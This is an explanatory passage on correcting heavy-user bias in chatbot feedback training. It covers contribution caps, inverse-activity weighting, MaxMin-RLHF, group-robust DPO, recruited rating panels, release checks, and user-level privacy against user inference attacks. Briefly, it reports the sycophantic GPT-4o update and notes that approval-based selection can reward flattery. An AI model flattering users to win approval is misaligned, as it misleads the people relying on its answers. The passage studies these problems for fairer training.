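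The researchers tested both on a model with 350 million weights, using news articles and posts from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Drawing people generally worked better when each person's examples were varied. A later account, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), reports that when drawing examples, the median number of examples per person was an effective cap on each person's contribution. The median in the chatbot example is 2, so a developer following this advice for privacy would also remove the heavy-user bias. Neither publication measured whether the trained models suited light users better.

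### Weighting instead of discarding

A developer can keep all the data and apply user weighting, also known as inverse-activity weighting because each example's weight falls as the person's activity rises. The same idea works for groups:

weight of each example = group's share of users / group's share of examples.

In the chatbot example, each rating from a heavy user gets a weight of 5%/72%, or about 0.07, and each rating from a light user gets 95%/28%, or about 3.4. Support for A is then 32.5%, the same as with a cap of 2. Reweighting is only about 5% more efficient than the cap here, because the heavy users' extra ratings count for so little. Its main advantage is that it keeps unusual examples in the data. For example, one of Tomas's 300 messages might be the only one about a rare programming language.

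In the most direct test, the *InitGen* study of an assistant's suggestions, giving active users less weight raised click-through slightly. In recommenders, a compromise between weighting by user and weighting by interaction was usually the most accurate.

Developers can also weight the data to match a survey of all users. Suppose a survey finds that 40% of users are beginners, but beginners left only 69 of the 6,900 ratings, or 1%. Each of their ratings then gets a weight of 40, and every other rating gets about 0.6. The number of equally weighted ratings that would give the same precision is

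(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which is only about 420. A few odd ratings from beginners could change the result. Developers can limit the largest weights, but that brings back some of the bias.

Weighting can't correct for users who never give feedback, because their share of the examples is zero and the formula divides by that share. Suppose the chatbot has another 1,000 users who never rate anything, and 10% of them prefer A. True support among all 2,000 users is then 21%. But support is 80% among heavy users and 30% among light users, so any weighting of the two groups gives a figure between 30% and 80%. A developer who doesn't know what the silent users prefer can conclude only that true support is between 16% and 66%.

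Matching a survey works only if the people in each group who rate resemble those who don't. Randomising what users see, as Pinterest did, fills gaps in what people reacted to but adds no reactions from people who stay silent. Asking some of the silent users would help much more. If 100 of them, chosen at random, all answered, the developer would know their preference to within about 6 points.

*Tournesol* (2021) describes a platform where volunteers judge online content. Its founders expected young, male, technology-minded people to be over-represented. They were considering giving more weight to votes from people in under-represented communities, but had not settled on a method. Such a scheme needs volunteers' personal details, and it gives a lot of power to the few members of a small group who take part.

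Not everyone thinks equal treatment is the right goal. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) proposes checking whether a recommender gives better results to people whose data contributes more to its training. It estimates contribution partly from how well each person's interactions fit the model and how strongly those interactions would change it. According to the paper, this estimate does not measure what a person is entitled to. Even if frequent contributors deserve better recommendations, that does not mean they should decide how a chatbot answers everyone else.

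### Protecting the worst-served group

User weighting still lets a large group outvote a small one. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training for whichever group currently does worst:

maximise (lowest average reward of any group − β × distance from the starting model).

The developer first has to know who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues infer this from the ratings. They start with two reward models and assign each person to the one that better predicts that person's choices overall. They retrain each model on the ratings from the people assigned to it, then repeat both steps. The method needs no labels such as age or country, but the developer must know which ratings came from the same person and decide how many groups to look for.

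In the larger test, GPT-4 played 60 raters, each with one of two sets of preferences, and the method had placed every rater in the right group after four rounds. Real light users would be harder to place, because someone who has left two ratings provides very little data.

For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary single reward models on different mixtures of the two groups. The table shows how often each reward model predicted a group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging from that group's point of view, preferred the final model's answers to the starting model's.

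| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

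A 2-to-1 imbalance between the groups was enough to make the reward model worse than chance at predicting the minority's choices. The researchers varied the number of people in each group. Two groups of equal size could presumably produce the same imbalance if one rated twice as much, but the researchers did not test this.

The last row is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks. The researchers say they split the raters evenly when inferring the groups, so the fairest comparison may be with the first row, where the gap for the second group is 8 points. The test also used only 50 prompts.

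Protecting the worst-served group is a different goal from counting everyone equally. The chatbot example shows the difference if each answer must use one of the two styles and the model cannot tell who is asking.

| Objective | Answers in style A | Heavy users get their preferred style | Light users get their preferred style | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of ratings | 100% | 80% | 30% | 32.5% |
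| Follow the majority of users | 0% | 20% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Protect the worst-served group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Once the developer counts people equally, the 50 heavy users become the badly served minority. Protecting them means giving the other 950 people a worse chatbot. This may be right if the minority would otherwise suffer serious harm, but it is hard to justify if they only prefer bullet points. Much of the conflict disappears if the model can adapt to each person, for example by using a description of the user.

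Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build the same aim into DPO and similar methods. During training, each group's weight changes as follows:

new weight = old weight × e^(η × the group's error), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1,

where η controls how quickly the weights change. The model therefore learns more from the groups it is failing.

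On artificial data, this method beat both ordinary training and weighting by inverse group size. Its advantage over inverse-size weighting was smaller when the groups differed mainly in size. When the groups were equally large but had different preferences, inverse-size weighting had no effect because there was no size imbalance to correct. By analogy, inverse-activity weighting should remove most of the harm if light users are only under-represented, but not if their requests are also harder to learn.

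The researchers also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. But they had the country's name for every example and included it in the prompt. A chatbot's developer could use its own records to label accounts as heavy or light, though neither paper tried this. Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances worst-case and average performance.

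The worst-case objective for departing users uses no group labels. *MPO* (2025) mixes groups' preferences after training instead of during it, and argues that MaxMin-RLHF has practical limitations.

### Asking a recruited panel

A developer can also choose the raters itself. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples matched to the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised training, participants came from 75 countries and first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they use language models. They then wrote an opening message, rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

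Every rating carries a code for the person who gave it, so researchers can recalculate which model would have come first if they had asked only some of the participants. Changing the mix of participants can change the order even if everyone's opinions stay the same. Suppose people under 35 give one model an average of 80 points and older people give it 60, while everyone gives a second model 70. The first model wins 74 to 70 if 70% of the raters are under 35, and loses 68 to 70 if 40% are.

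The survey on people's use of language models would also let researchers compare frequent and occasional users. The comparison would rely on self-reported use, but it could include people who rarely use a chatbot and would never press its feedback buttons.

Paid panels also have drawbacks. Crowdworkers are used to online tasks, which may make them better at using a chatbot than many light users are. They chat as part of a study, so they may rate an answer highly even if it would fail them at work. Their conversations average 3.4 turns, so they have little chance to tire of a chatbot's personality, as some ChatGPT users did when they came to dislike its flattery. A panel is therefore better for checking what different people prefer than for replacing all the feedback from real use.

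### Using feedback as a check

Heavy users are a problem when they set the model's goals, but they are very useful for finding faults. If a fault affects one answer in 1,000, Tomas has a 26% chance of seeing it among his 300 answers, while Ruth has a 1% chance with her ten. A deleted file is a fault whoever reports it. A developer can investigate Tomas's complaint, write a test for the fault and fix it without teaching the model to prefer his style. Replit already uses rollbacks in a similar way.

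A developer can also use feedback to block a bad release. This still favours what the raters like, but much more weakly than choosing the version they like best. If versions differ at random, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for user approval. Rejecting only the worst tenth leaves versions that average about 0.2 standard deviations above it. If flattery is correlated with approval, rejecting the worst tenth selects for about a sixth as much flattery as picking the best of five.

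Meta has the best evidence that such a check could work, because its heart reward model predicted well how often live users would react with a heart to earlier versions of its chatbot. But OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which was trained on thumbs ratings, looked good in an A/B test. A check works best if it uses signals that the training did not reward.

Developers should also look at light users separately. The jackknife can correct some test averages for missing visitors, but it does not reveal which users a change has harmed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of light users who complain, a test would need about 3,800 light users on each version. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% threshold, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one test.

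Google already caps each user's contribution when it studies how people use a product. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which a language model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and the company's analysts receive noisy totals. The system can set the caps automatically, because analysts may not know how much people typically contribute. According to the paper, a cap that is too low distorts the totals, and one that is too high makes them unreliable. The system shows that caps are practical in a live product, but not how they affect training, since the totals aren't used to reward a model.

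### Privacy risks for heavy contributors

Privacy gives heavy users their own reason to want a cap. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) shows that outsiders can sometimes work out whether a person's writing helped train a model, and that people who contributed a large share of the data are easier to detect.

The attacker needs a few texts by the person, which need not come from the training data, and a way to see how probable the model finds them. The attacker then calculates

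score = average of log(probability under the trained model / probability under a similar model that did not learn from this person).

A high score suggests that the model has learned the person's habits. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the expected score is at most

the person's share of the training data × how unusual their writing is,

with unusualness measured by a standard statistical distance. Halving someone's share therefore halves this ceiling.

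The attack was tested on small models trained on emails, news and Reddit comments. Its success rate is the chance that it gives a higher score to someone whose data the model was trained on than to someone whose data was left out, so guessing gives 50%. The attack reached 88% on emails from 136 Enron senders, 66% on articles from 2,839 news sites and 56% on comments from 5,194 Reddit users. The datasets differ in more than the number of contributors, since emails also contain names and signatures.

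In one experiment, capping the number of documents per user made users much harder to detect. The researchers planted artificial users who repeated a short phrase in every document. On the news data, the attack detected these users 77% of the time by the same measure when each had 100 documents in the training data, but did little better than guessing when each had five. The pattern was similar on Reddit. The researchers note that such strict limits are practical only for developers with many users, such as those of the largest chatbots.

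Other defences worked less well. Removing duplicate news articles lowered the attack's success from 65.7% to 59.1%. Limiting how strongly each example could change the model had no effect. Adding differential privacy for single emails lowered success from 88% to between 65% and 68%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

Protecting single examples gives heavy users less protection because the basic guarantee weakens with each example a person contributes. Chua and colleagues explain that a guarantee of ε for one record becomes at most kε for a person with k records. With ε = 0.1, the data from someone with ten ratings can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.7, and the data from someone with 100 ratings by a factor of up to 22,000. Protecting each person's whole contribution gives everyone the same guarantee.

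Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to give reward models this stronger protection in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Their method averages each person's influence, removes people whose influence is far from everyone else's, and then adds noise. In summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model beat the starting model 63% of the time with ε = 8 but only 39% of the time with the stricter ε = 3, so training under the stricter privacy guarantee made the model worse at this task.

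Every artificial user in that experiment contributed the same number of ratings, so the experiment could not show how the method affects heavy users. Removing outliers could also exclude people with unusual but sincere preferences, as troll filters can.

### Which tests used real feedback

The table lists the most realistic data used to test each correction. Only inverse-activity weighting and release checks have results from people reacting to a deployed AI product, and neither result shows whether a general chatbot improved for its light users.

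| Correction | Most realistic data | Was it feedback on a deployed AI product? |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution cap | Enron emails, news articles and Stack Overflow posts | No, though OpenAI capped InstructGPT prompts and Google caps Recorder data |
| Inverse-activity weighting | Clicks on the suggestions studied in *InitGen* | Yes |
| Weighting to a population survey | None; Tournesol's founders were only considering it | No |
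| Protecting the worst-served group | Ratings simulated by GPT-4, and survey answers from five countries | No |
| Recruited panel | 1,500 people's ratings of their own conversations | No, the raters were paid participants |
| Blocking releases | Live heart rates for ten versions of Meta's chatbot | Yes, but Meta compared past versions and did not report blocking one |
| Privacy for each person's whole contribution | Film reviews and Reddit summaries, divided among artificial users | No |
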